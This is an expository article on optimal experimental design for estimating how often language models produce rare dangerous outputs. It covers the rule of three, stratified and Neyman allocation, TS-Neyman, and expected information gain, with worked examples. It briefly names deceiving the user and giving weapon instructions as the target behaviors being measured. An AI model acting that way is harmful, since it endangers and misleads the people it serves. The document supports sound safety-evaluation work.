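# Optimal experimental design for estimating the rates of rare dangerous model behaviors

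## The rate being estimated and the cost of plain random testing

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics for choosing measurements well when each one takes time or money. Statisticians developed it for farm plots, chemical plants and clinical trials. The same problem now comes up with language models, programs that write text in answer to a prompt, when we want to measure how often a model does something dangerous, such as giving working instructions for a weapon or deceiving the person it works for. Recent models do such things rarely, which makes the rate hard to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a test set typically holds hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day, so a behavior that never appears in testing can still occur daily in use.

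### The failure rate

The failure rate, p, is the probability that one test ends in failure. It depends on the prompt distribution, the model, the target behavior and the judge. Each test draws one prompt at random from the prompt distribution, which might give every user message from last month an equal chance. The test then samples one answer from the model, which answers partly at random and so can respond differently to the same prompt. The target behavior is the dangerous behavior being measured, and the tester defines it with a yes-or-no rule about the output. A judge, either a person or a program, applies that rule to the answer, and the test counts as a failure if the judge finds the target behavior.

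ARC, the Alignment Research Center, writes this as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for a prompt x drawn from the distribution D, where M is the model and C is the yes-or-no property. This treats the model as deterministic. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, allow for randomness and write p = E[c(X, Z)], the average of c over both X and Z. Here X is the starting situation, which the tester can choose, Z is all the randomness that the tester can neither control nor observe, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The formal difference is small, because random bits can be treated as part of the input along with the prompt, as Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation*. It matters more to a tester, who can choose the prompt but not Z.

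A model's failure rate is defined only for a given prompt distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) compare models on machine-made prompts and warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common a behavior is in deployment. The judge's errors and any mismatch between test prompts and real ones also carry over into any estimate of p.

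Chance affects both which prompt arrives and which answer the model samples. For a fixed prompt x, let q(x) be the prompt-level failure probability, which is the share of answers that would be failures if the model answered x many times. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. The failure rate p is the average of q(x) over the prompt distribution, so very different sets of q(x) values can give the same p. If p is one in a million, every prompt might have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, or one prompt in a million might fail every time and the rest never. Plain random testing, which draws prompts, samples one answer to each and counts failures, cannot distinguish these two cases.

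Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied only the second source of chance. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models and scored the answers with an automatic judge. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% drew at least one. The switch to random sampling may explain some of the increase, but many of the requests clearly had a small but nonzero q(x). The 74% is not an estimate of p for ordinary use, where few prompts are like these.

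### Four tasks that need different tests

Finding one failure is easily confused with estimating how often failures occur. Red teaming is the deliberate search for prompts that break a model. Eshra and colleagues note that developers can learn from it where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is. Uesato and colleagues point out that a searcher who knew every situation's failure probability would find a failure fastest, on average, by repeatedly trying the situation most likely to produce one, which would reveal nothing about the average rate. In their experiments with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, a guided search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, while a guided method needed 15,000 to estimate the rate of falls to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

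An estimate of p must be close in relative terms, since an error of one in 100,000 is trivial when the rate is 1% but is ten times the rate itself when the rate is one in a million. The direction of the error also matters. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that an underestimate can hide a real failure mode, while an overestimate raises false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place.

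A developer may need only an upper bound on p, or a decision about whether p exceeds a threshold, rather than an estimate. A tester can establish an upper bound without seeing any failures. The number of tests needed for a decision depends on how close p is to the threshold. If the true rate is a hundred times the threshold, a sequential design can stop a few tests after the first failures. If the rate is within a few percent of the threshold, the decision takes more tests than a good estimate would.

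### Why one in a million is not small

The more people use a model, the smaller the failure rates that deserve attention. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that by mid-2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users and received over 2.5 billion messages a day. The title of a later BNN Bloomberg article, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), gives a newer user count. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means an average of 1,000 failures a day, or one every 86 seconds, and a rate of one in a billion means an average of one a day. If the failure rate is p, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a smaller service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million rate would see at least one failure on about 63% of days.

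A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude replies, but intolerable if they were usable recipes for a nerve agent. Hilton adds that tiny rates matter because they can rise a great deal when the prompts change, for example when an attacker starts to choose them.

### How many tests an estimate takes

Score each test 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average score is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is p(1 − p). The natural estimate of p is the share of failures in n independent tests, and averaging divides the variance by n, giving p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's miss. Dividing by p turns it into a relative standard error:

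√((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, the relative error of the estimate is very nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million tests, and halving the error to 5% takes about 400 million.

| Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing any failure | Tests for 10% relative standard error |
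|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 100 billion |

OpenAI has tried plain random testing on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehavior with automatic judges. They later checked the predictions against about 1.3 million conversations from real traffic over four model releases. For GPT-5.4, the check used roughly 700,000 replies, and disallowed content about self-harm appeared in 3.7 per 100,000. That is about 26 failures, which gives a respectable relative error of about 20%. If a behavior occurred in one reply per million, a sample of the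 same size would contain 0.7 failures on average, and about half of such samples would contain none.

Such an estimate has no bias. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate a tester would get by repeating the whole campaign many times, and variance measures how widely those estimates scatter. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate in every campaign. With p at one in a million and 10,000 tests per campaign, about 99% of campaigns find no failures and give an estimate of zero, and nearly all the rest find one failure and give an estimate 100 times too high.

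### What a clean run supports

Suppose n tests produce no failures. If the failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The general form replaces 3 with −ln α, where α is the accepted risk of error, so the limit at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a similarly flexible formula for early clinical trials.

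By the same arithmetic, 2/p random tests have a chance of e^−2, or 13.5%, of finding no failures. (An appendix to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* mistakenly puts this chance above one half.) The humanoid in that paper fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 random episodes, more than its entire training used, would still have had about a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

A million clean tests thus support the claim that p is below three in a million, but not that the behavior never happens. At a billion queries a day, that limit still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, gives the rule of three and recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Weak detection raises the limit considerably. Williams and colleagues assumed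 that they would recognize a new kind of misbehavior in their audit only after ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 replies, they could then rule out only rates above 0.00286%, nearly seven times the 0.00043% that the rule of three would give.

The rule also needs independent tests, and here the two sources of chance matter. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts, samples 1,000 answers to each and sees no failure. That looks like a million clean tests and a limit of three in a million. But if one prompt in 10,000 fails every time, the true rate is 100 in a million, and a draw of 1,000 prompts misses all such prompts about 90% of the time. The variance formula shows why. With m prompts and k answers to each, the estimate has variance

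Var(q)/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(mk)

where Var(q) is the variance of q(x) across prompts and E[q(1 − q)] is the average scatter of answers to one prompt. Extra answers shrink only the second term. For estimating p at a fixed number of tests, new prompts are never worse than repeats, though repeats are the only way to learn q(x) itself.

A 95% limit describes how the procedure performs over many campaigns. To say that p lies below 3/n with 95% probability, the tester also needs a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about p before testing. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results to give an updated distribution, the posterior. Williams and colleagues use a standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, which gives a posterior mean of (K + ½)/(n + 1) after K failures in n tests. A uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives (K + 1)/(n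 + 2). After 100 failures, the two means differ by about half a percent. After a million tests with no failures, they are about 0.5 in a million and 1 in a million, a factor of two that comes entirely from the prior. With no failures, the 95% posterior upper limits are about 1.9/n under the Jeffreys prior and 3/n under the uniform prior.

### What a test costs

The first cost of a test is running the model, which is much more expensive for agents, models that work through a long task in many steps with tools. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a pass through its multimodal counterpart costs over $2,200 for the most expensive model. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents work through replayed world events, a run costs about $50 with one model and $150 with another.

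Judging the outputs adds to this cost, sometimes a lot. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, budgets about $1,812 to generate the runs and $1,131, or 38% of the total, to evaluate them. Simple checks are far cheaper. *FutureSim* spends less than $50 on over 10,000 automatic comparisons of answers, or under half a cent per comparison. Even at half a cent each, judging 100 million outputs would cost $500,000. Running an agent 100 million times at $50 per run would cost $5 billion. A person reviewing 100 million outputs at one minute each would need about 800 working years. In practice, people look only at outputs that a program has flagged, so whatever the program misses goes uncounted.

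Experimental design can reach the same precision as plain random testing with far fewer tests. Precision depends on the number of failures seen, so the tester favors tests that are likely to produce failures and then corrects the estimate for that selection. To estimate the humanoid's rate of falls to within a factor of three, Uesato and colleagues needed 510,000 random episodes, but only 15,000 with their guided method. That method concentrated on starting positions that a predictor had learned to mark as risky from weaker versions of the same agent. The saving depends on an assumption that plain random testing doesn't need, that the finished agent fails in ways related to the weaker versions' failures. If the predictor rates a dangerous starting position as safe, the guided method seldom tests it, and with a limited number of tests the estimate will often be too low. Other designs rely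 on different assumptions, such as how failures cluster among prompts or how quickly they become rarer as severity rises.

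## Dividing a test budget among groups of prompts

The simplest way to favor tests that are likely to fail is to sort prompts into groups and test some groups more heavily than their share of traffic calls for. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The groups might be topics, languages or ranges of a lightweight classifier's score. The tester must know each group's share of traffic, which can be counted from logs, and be able to draw prompts at random within each group. To estimate p, the tester multiplies each group's observed failure rate by its share of traffic and adds up the results, which corrects for the uneven testing. If the tester fixes the division in advance and gives every group at least one test, the estimate is unbiased, even if the groups are badly chosen.

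### The square-root rule

Suppose group h has a share W_h of the traffic and a failure rate p_h, and receives n_h of the n tests. A single test in the group has standard deviation σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), and the estimate of p has variance

Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h

where the sum runs over the groups. One more test in group h lowers the sum by W_h²σ_h²/(n_h(n_h + 1)). A tester who knew the rates could build a division one test at a time, always choosing the group with the largest reduction. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that this greedy procedure gives the smallest possible variance at every budget. It makes n_h very nearly proportional to W_hσ_h. That division is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, and its variance is (Σ W_hσ_h)²/n.

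When failures are rare, σ_h is nearly √p_h, so the number of tests in group h should be proportional to W_h√p_h. A group that fails 100 times as often as another therefore gets only 10 times as many tests per unit of traffic. The same square root appears in importance sampling, which reweights individual prompts instead of groups.

If a test in group h costs c_h, the number of tests in that group should be proportional to W_hσ_h/√c_h. If one group's tests become 100 times as expensive, perhaps because they are long agent runs, its number of tests falls to a tenth relative to the other groups, but its spending relative to theirs still rises tenfold.

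### A three-group example

Suppose a developer can run 100,000 tests and sorts traffic into everyday requests, requests on sensitive subjects, and requests that a filter flags as hazardous.

| Group | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Tests in proportion to traffic | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.90 | 1 in 10 million | 90,000 | about 18,200 (18%) |
| Sensitive | 0.09 | 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | about 18,200 (18%) |
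| Flagged | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | about 63,600 (64%) |

The overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, and flagged requests account for 99% of it. Plain random testing would find about 10 failures, giving a relative standard error of 31%. Neyman allocation would find about 640 and reduce the error to 4.9%. Its variance is about 41 times smaller, and plain random testing would need about 4.1 million tests to match it.

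Splitting the tests in proportion to traffic cuts the variance by only about 1%. It fixes how many tests each group gets, which plain random testing leaves to chance, but that chance matters little here. Nearly all the variance comes from whether 1,000 flagged prompts happen to produce 7 failures or 13. An equal three-way split does surprisingly well, with a relative error of 5.8%, and it requires no knowledge of the rates. Most of the gain in this example comes from having a filter that isolates the dangerous 1% of traffic. (A design that maximized expected information gain, the predicted reduction in uncertainty, about the three rates themselves would divide the tests differently again, because traffic shares play no part in that goal.)

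The 18,200 everyday tests have about a 0.2% chance of producing even one failure. They are included to limit how much a chance failure would distort the estimate of p. One failure among them would raise the estimate by about half, and by more if there were fewer everyday tests.

The 4.9% error also depends on the everyday rate being one in 10 million. Without that assumption, 18,200 everyday tests with no failures give a 95% upper bound of 1.6 in 10,000 on the everyday rate, by the rule of three. At that rate, everyday requests could contribute more to p than the whole estimate. Plain random testing would include about 90,000 everyday tests, and if none of them failed, the bound would be a fifth as large. So the allocation that gives the best estimate under the assumed rates gives a weaker guarantee if those rates might be wrong.

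### When the pilot finds nothing

In practice the tester doesn't know the rates, but can run a small pilot in each group, estimate the standard deviations from it, and put the estimates into Neyman's formula. This plug-in rule breaks down when failures are rare, because a group with no failures in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero and the formula gives it no further tests.

With 1,000 pilot tests per group, the sensitive requests above would show no failures 99% of the time and the everyday requests 99.99% of the time. The remaining 97,000 tests would then all go to flagged requests. If the everyday rate were actually one in 10,000, p would nearly double, but the pilot would still show no everyday failures about 90% of the time. In those cases, the tester would report about half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of about 3% of the estimate.

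In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) analyzes the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control, where the two arms correspond to the groups. Yamin proves that the plug-in rule's worst-case expected variance is infinite for a pilot of any finite size, because the rule can leave an arm with no observations in the main experiment. In simulations based on four field experiments, the plug-in rule had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings with a pilot of 30.

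Even when no pilot estimate is exactly zero, noise in the pilot can make the plug-in rule do worse than an equal split. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, find that this can happen when the two standard deviations are similar. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the rule does worse unless one standard deviation is at least about 1.43 times the other. It also does badly when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values supply much of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a yes-or-no failure with a small rate p has a kurtosis of about 1/p, or 100,000 for the sensitive requests.

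One fix is to guarantee every group a minimum share of the tests. Yamin objects that the tester has to choose the minimum before seeing any data. A large minimum wastes tests if the pilot turns out to be informative, and a small one gives little protection. Yamin's rule instead builds a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and, when there are two groups, puts the midpoints into Neyman's formula. Applied to failure rates, the rule treats a group with no failures in M pilot tests roughly as if its rate were 3/(4M), a quarter of the rule-of-three limit. The group therefore keeps receiving tests until there is enough evidence to reduce its share.

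Other rules use the upper end of the interval. *Toward Optimal Stratification for Stratified Monte-Carlo Integration* (2013) describes MC-UCB, which allocates tests to each group in proportion to its share times an upper confidence bound on its standard deviation. The version in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) adds a margin proportional to √(log n/n_h) to each group's estimated variance. That margin is far too wide for rare failures. With 100,000 total tests, 18,000 of them in the sensitive group, and a constant of 1, the margin is about 0.025, or 2,500 times the group's true variance. Because a margin that large would mostly determine the allocation, a rule of this kind needs bounds designed for rare yes-or-no events.

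A larger pilot helps only up to a point. Yamin recommends about n^(2/3) pilot observations, or roughly 100 out of 1,000, and shows that a pilot of this size comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case performance. For a million tests, the formula gives 10,000 pilot observations. If these were split evenly between two groups, the pilot would still miss a behavior that occurs in one group at a rate of one in 100,000 about 95% of the time.

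### TS-Neyman

Morikawa and colleagues avoid a separate decision about a pilot by updating the allocation after every test. Their method, TS-Neyman, uses Thompson sampling, a standard way of making repeated choices under uncertainty. For each choice, Thompson sampling randomly draws one plausible set of values for the unknown quantities, then acts as if those values were true.

1. Run a few tests in every group, at least two in each.
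2. For each group, combine the results so far with a prior to get a posterior distribution for the group's variance.
3. Draw one variance at random from each posterior.
4. Use the drawn variances to calculate how much one more test in each group would reduce the variance of the estimate.
5. Run the next test in the group with the largest reduction, update its posterior, and go back to step 3.

A group with few tests has a wide posterior, so the variance drawn for it is sometimes large, and the group then gets another test. The prior also keeps the variance above zero for a group whose tests have shown no dangerous behavior. As results accumulate, the posteriors narrow and the draws settle near the true values. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the division of tests converges to Neyman allocation as the budget grows, if the number of groups is fixed and every group has nonzero variance.

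They tested the method on a simulated population of 100,000 items in five groups, with error rates from 2% to 35%. They also trained a classifier on a public collection of online comments, sorted the comments by the classifier's confidence, and estimated how often it was wrong. Budgets ran from 100 to 2,000 tests. The table gives the range of mean squared errors as multiples of the error under Neyman allocation with known variances.

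| Rule | Simulated errors | Comment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal split | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Plug-in after a pilot | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in, updated after every test | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

(Values below 1 are presumably simulation noise.) Updating after every test doesn't fix the plug-in rule, because the rule stops testing any group whose estimated variance is zero, so that estimate is never corrected. On the comments, its relative error grew with every increase in budget because the extra tests went to groups it already favored, while the error from the neglected groups stayed the same. With 2,000 tests, it gave 1,506 to the least confident fifth of the comments, compared with 703 under the best division and 695 under TS-Neyman.

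These error rates are thousands of times higher than the ones that matter for rare dangerous behavior, and at low rates the variance estimates depend mostly on the prior. In a group with no failures, the estimated variance after n_h tests is roughly a constant divided by n_h, and the constant depends only on the prior. One of the priors that Morikawa and colleagues tried gives a variance of 0.25 the weight of two observations. With that prior in the three-group example, if no failures turn up outside the flagged group, the algorithm's formulas lead to a split of about 62% everyday, 13% sensitive and 24% flagged. The resulting variance is about twice the optimum. It is about 21 times lower than with plain random testing, but somewhat higher than with an equal split.

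### Letting a smaller model choose the groups

The information used to set the allocation can also come from a model other than the one under test. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, cheaper model for this purpose. The smaller model answers every question in the pool ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form their own group. The method also uses the agreement among answers to guess each group's standard deviation, and adds 0.75 to each guess so that no group's allocation falls close to zero. People then label a sample of the target model's answers.

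The researchers measured accuracy on three language benchmarks and one that combines images and text. With 70 labels, the method cut mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It needed 15.0% to 28.0% fewer labels (22.9% on average) to reach the same precision. On one benchmark, splitting labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 91.4% of the error from uniform sampling. Using the stand-in's guesses to split them reduced it to 83.7%, close to the 82.8% possible with the true standard deviations.

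An exam question that one model finds hard is often hard for a related model. It is less clear whether disagreement among a small model's answers would identify prompts on which a larger model behaves dangerously, and the study did not test this. The offset would also need to change. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, so with an offset of 0.75 no prompt can be more than about 1.7 times as likely to get a test as any other. In the three-group example, a flagged prompt should ideally be about 315 times as likely to get a test as an everyday prompt. Even with perfect guesses at the standard deviations, the formula with this offset would cut the variance in that example by only about 12%.

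### More prompts or more answers

A tester also has to decide how many answers to sample from each prompt. If new prompts are free, the best number is one, because repeating a prompt is never better than using a new one for estimating p. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related average over prompts and answers.

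Prompts are not always free. A realistic agent task may take an expert hours to write. If a new prompt costs c_p and each answer costs c_a, the number of answers per prompt that minimizes the variance for a given total cost is

k = √((c_p/c_a) · E[q(1 − q)]/Var(q))

Suppose 1% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, and each prompt costs $5 and each answer one cent. The best number of answers per prompt is about 67. If the dangerous prompts failed every time, E[q(1 − q)] would be zero and a second answer to the same prompt would add no information, whatever the prompts cost.

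The best way to divide the budget also depends on the purpose of the test. For comparisons between two models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can give more reproducible results than the same total number of responses spread over more items. A likely reason is that both models answer the same items, so differences between items partly cancel.

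If the tester only wants the average failure rate over a fixed set of prompts, as in a standard benchmark, the variance between prompts does not add to the estimate's error. Each prompt can then be its own group, and Neyman allocation samples the most answers for prompts on which the model fails about half the time.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method for this case. The tester first collects the same small number of answers to every prompt. A statistical model then uses the results from all the prompts to make an estimate for each one. A prompt that passed every first-stage test still has a positive estimated variance, and every prompt gets at least one new answer in the second stage. The final estimate is unbiased because it combines the two stages with weights that the tester fixes beforehand. TS-Neyman's estimate is not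 guaranteed to be unbiased with a finite budget, because early results influence how many tests each group gets.

To measure the gain, Shen and colleagues collected 1,024 answers from each of six open models to each of 1,418 problems in mathematics, science and programming, 8.7 million answers in all. They replayed the method on 107 combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with equal repetition, it reduced variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 answers per prompt and 33.6% with 64. A plug-in version reduced variance by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even though they tuned and scored it on the same data. Knowing the true probabilities would have allowed a reduction of about 60%. They also adapted TS-Neyman to yes-or-no outcomes and tuned it with hindsight, and its reduction was within two percentage points of their method's at every budget.

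The method did worse than equal repetition on one combination, by up to 2.4%. In that combination, the model succeeded less than 20% or more than 80% of the time on 96 of the 100 problems. The short pilot could not reliably rank prompts with rates so close to 0% or 100%, and when failures are rare, nearly every prompt has a failure rate close to 0%.

Adaptive testing also takes time because later tests must wait for earlier results. In the same study, waiting for the whole pilot to finish added between 11% and 34% to the running time. Starting likely follow-up tests early reduced this to between 3% and 11%. Even so, with only 8 answers per prompt, a tester could have reached about the same precision sooner by simply running more tests. The basic form of TS-Neyman is harder to run in parallel because it needs each result before it can choose the next test.

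### Finding failing prompts

A tester who wants to fix a model may care less about p than about which prompts can make it fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows how much these two goals differ. The study tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt 5 times, and then 150 times in a separate run.

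| | Qwen, 5 answers | Qwen, 150 answers | Gemma, 5 answers | Gemma, 150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The longer run added almost nothing to the estimate of the average failure rate over these prompts. Five answers often miss a prompt that seldom fails, but there are many such prompts, and their combined failure rate in five answers is close to the expected rate. The longer run did find more failing prompts, twice as many for Qwen and more than three times as many for Gemma.

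The two goals also call for different allocations. A search for failing prompts gains nothing from testing a prompt again once it has failed, so it should move on to prompts that have not yet failed, starting with those most likely to. An estimate of the average failure rate over a fixed set of prompts may need many more answers from a prompt that has already failed, particularly if it fails about half the time.

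Broadwater and Broadwater did this with a classifier trained on the five-answer results and the prompts' wording and meaning. It ranked the prompts that had shown no failure, and every prompt it scored came from a category it had not trained on. Of the 4,923 such prompts for Qwen, 790 failed at least once in the longer run. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of those 790, about 2.5 times as many as a random tenth would. For Gemma, the top-ranked tenth contained 18.7% of the prompts that later failed. A much simpler ranking, by similarity to the nearest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, with 2.4 times the random rate for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma. The automatic judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers, so some of the later failures may be judging errors.

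Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating the failure rate among the selected prompts as the rate for the whole population. Nearly three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top tenth. In the three-group example, a tester who only wanted to find failures would spend all 100,000 tests on flagged requests. The tester would find about 1,000 failures, compared with 640 under Neyman allocation, but would learn nothing about the other 99% of traffic.

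## Expected information gain and what it should be about

Neyman allocation is designed only to estimate the overall failure rate precisely. Expected information gain (EIG) is more general because it scores a test by how much the test should reduce uncertainty about any unknown quantity the tester chooses. EIG is awkward to use for rare failures because a single pass-or-fail test carries almost no information about them. A poor choice of quantity can also mean spending most of the testing budget on harmless prompts.

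### Entropy, divergence and information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If an outcome Y takes the value y with probability P(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a continuous unknown θ, such as a failure rate, entropy is an integral over the probability density π(θ) instead of a sum over outcomes. This integral can be negative, so only differences between entropies are meaningful.

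The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a tester who starts with the prior π(θ) and reaches the posterior π(θ|y) after seeing the result y, it is

D = ∫ π(θ|y) log₂[π(θ|y)/π(θ)] dθ

It is zero if the result leaves the tester's beliefs unchanged and positive otherwise.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that experimenters choose the experiment with the largest expected gain in information. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field, give several equivalent ways to write it:

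EIG = E[D] = H(θ) − E[H(θ|Y)] = H(Y) − E[H(Y|θ)]

The first form is the average distance the tester's beliefs will move. The second is the average fall in uncertainty about θ. The third is the part of the uncertainty about the outcome Y that would disappear if the tester knew θ. All three equal the mutual information between θ and Y, which is symmetric in the two variables.

### Why one test of a rare event is worth so little

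In the third form, E[H(Y|θ)] cannot be negative for a pass-or-fail outcome, so the EIG of a test cannot exceed H(Y), the entropy of its result. If the tester expects a failure with probability one in a million, that entropy is about 0.00002 bits, and gaining one bit about anything would take at least 47,000 such tests.

The actual gain is usually far below the ceiling. Suppose the tester's prior for p is Beta(1, 999). A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean a/(a + b), so this prior has a mean of one in 1,000. A failure adds 1 to a, and a pass adds 1 to b. One test has the following effects.

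| Result | Probability | Divergence from prior (bits) | Change in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.999 | 0.0000007 | −0.0014 |
| Failure | 0.001 | 0.61 | +0.83 |
| Average | | 0.0006 | −0.0006 |

The two measures of information agree on average but not for individual results. A failure moves the tester's beliefs a long way and leaves the tester more uncertain, because higher rates become plausible. A pass barely moves them but makes them slightly more precise. By either measure, the EIG is about 0.0006 bits, 5% of the 0.011-bit ceiling for this prior. The other 95% is randomness in the result that would remain even if the tester knew p exactly. A thousand such tests would together provide about 0.43 bits, roughly 30% less than 1,000 times the first test's value, because each test partly repeats what earlier ones showed.

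A graded score can give much more information than a pass/fail result. Suppose a judge gives each answer a severity score, the scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1, and a score above 4.75 counts as a failure. If μ is zero, the failure rate p is one in a million. Let the prior for μ be normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, which gives p about a two-thirds chance of being between roughly one in 4.5 million and one in 230,000. When the prior and the measurement noise are both normal, the expected information gain (EIG) from one score is ½ log₂(1 + prior variance/noise variance), which is 0.062 bits here. Recording only whether the score passed 4.75 would yield about 0.0000036 bits, roughly 1/17,000 as much.

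The score can never be less informative than the pass-or-fail result, because the tester can compute the result from the score. Huan and colleagues describe this as a basic requirement for any measure of information. But the factor of 17,000 depends on assuming that scores follow a normal curve. An ordinary score near zero gives information about the rate of scores above 4.75 only if the curve holds that far into the tail.

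Using log-probabilities requires a weaker assumption. If the tester has access to them, a single reading gives the probability that the model produces a specific dangerous output on a given prompt, without millions of sampled answers. This removes the randomness from sampling answers but not the randomness in which prompts arrive, and it works only when the tester can list the outputs that correspond to the target behavior.

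### Every group's rate or the total rate

Consider again a tester who divides n tests among groups of prompts. As before, group h has traffic share W_h, failure rate p_h and n_h tests, each with variance σ_h². An obvious choice is to maximize information about all the groups' rates. Once a group has shown several failures, the posterior for its rate is close to a normal distribution with variance σ_h²/n_h. A normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πev) in natural units, called nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. One more test therefore reduces the entropy by

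½ ln(σ_h²/n_h) − ½ ln(σ_h²/(n_h + 1)) = ½ ln(1 + 1/n_h) ≈ 1/(2n_h)

The failure rate cancels out of the expected information gain, which also doesn't depend on the group's share of traffic. If the groups' rates are independent, the best next test is always in the group with the fewest tests so far, so the tests tend toward an equal split. The result is almost the same for a group with no failures. With a uniform prior, its next test yields about 0.42/n_h nats instead of 0.5/n_h.

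When the target is the total rate, p = Σ W_h p_h, its posterior is approximately normal, with the same variance V that Neyman allocation minimizes. The information gained from one more test is half the logarithm of the ratio of the old V to the new one, so the most informative test lowers V the most. Always choosing that test leads to Neyman allocation.

Classical design theory makes the same distinction through its optimality criteria. A D-optimal design minimizes the joint uncertainty about all the parameters, while a c-optimal design minimizes the variance of one weighted sum of them. For independent groups, the D-optimal design splits the samples equally among them, and the c-optimal design with traffic shares as weights is Neyman allocation.

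In the three-group example of everyday, sensitive and flagged requests, the equal split has about 41% more variance than Neyman allocation. This modest loss depends on how the tester drew the groups. Suppose the tester divides everyday traffic into 98 equal topics, all with the same tiny failure rate. With 100 groups, the equal split gives 98% of the tests to everyday requests and 1% to flagged ones. Its variance rises to 44 times that of Neyman allocation, slightly worse than plain random testing. Neyman allocation doesn't change, because the 98 topics together receive the same share of tests as the single everyday group did.

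### Information about predictions

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in methods that choose which examples to label when training a classifier. The standard score, BALD, is the EIG about the classifier's parameters, and it does not depend on which inputs the classifier will face in use. In one of their examples, the tester wants to predict a smooth random function on the interval from 0 to 1 but measures it at points farther and farther from that interval. The information about the function as a whole grows without limit, while the information about the predictions of interest falls to zero.

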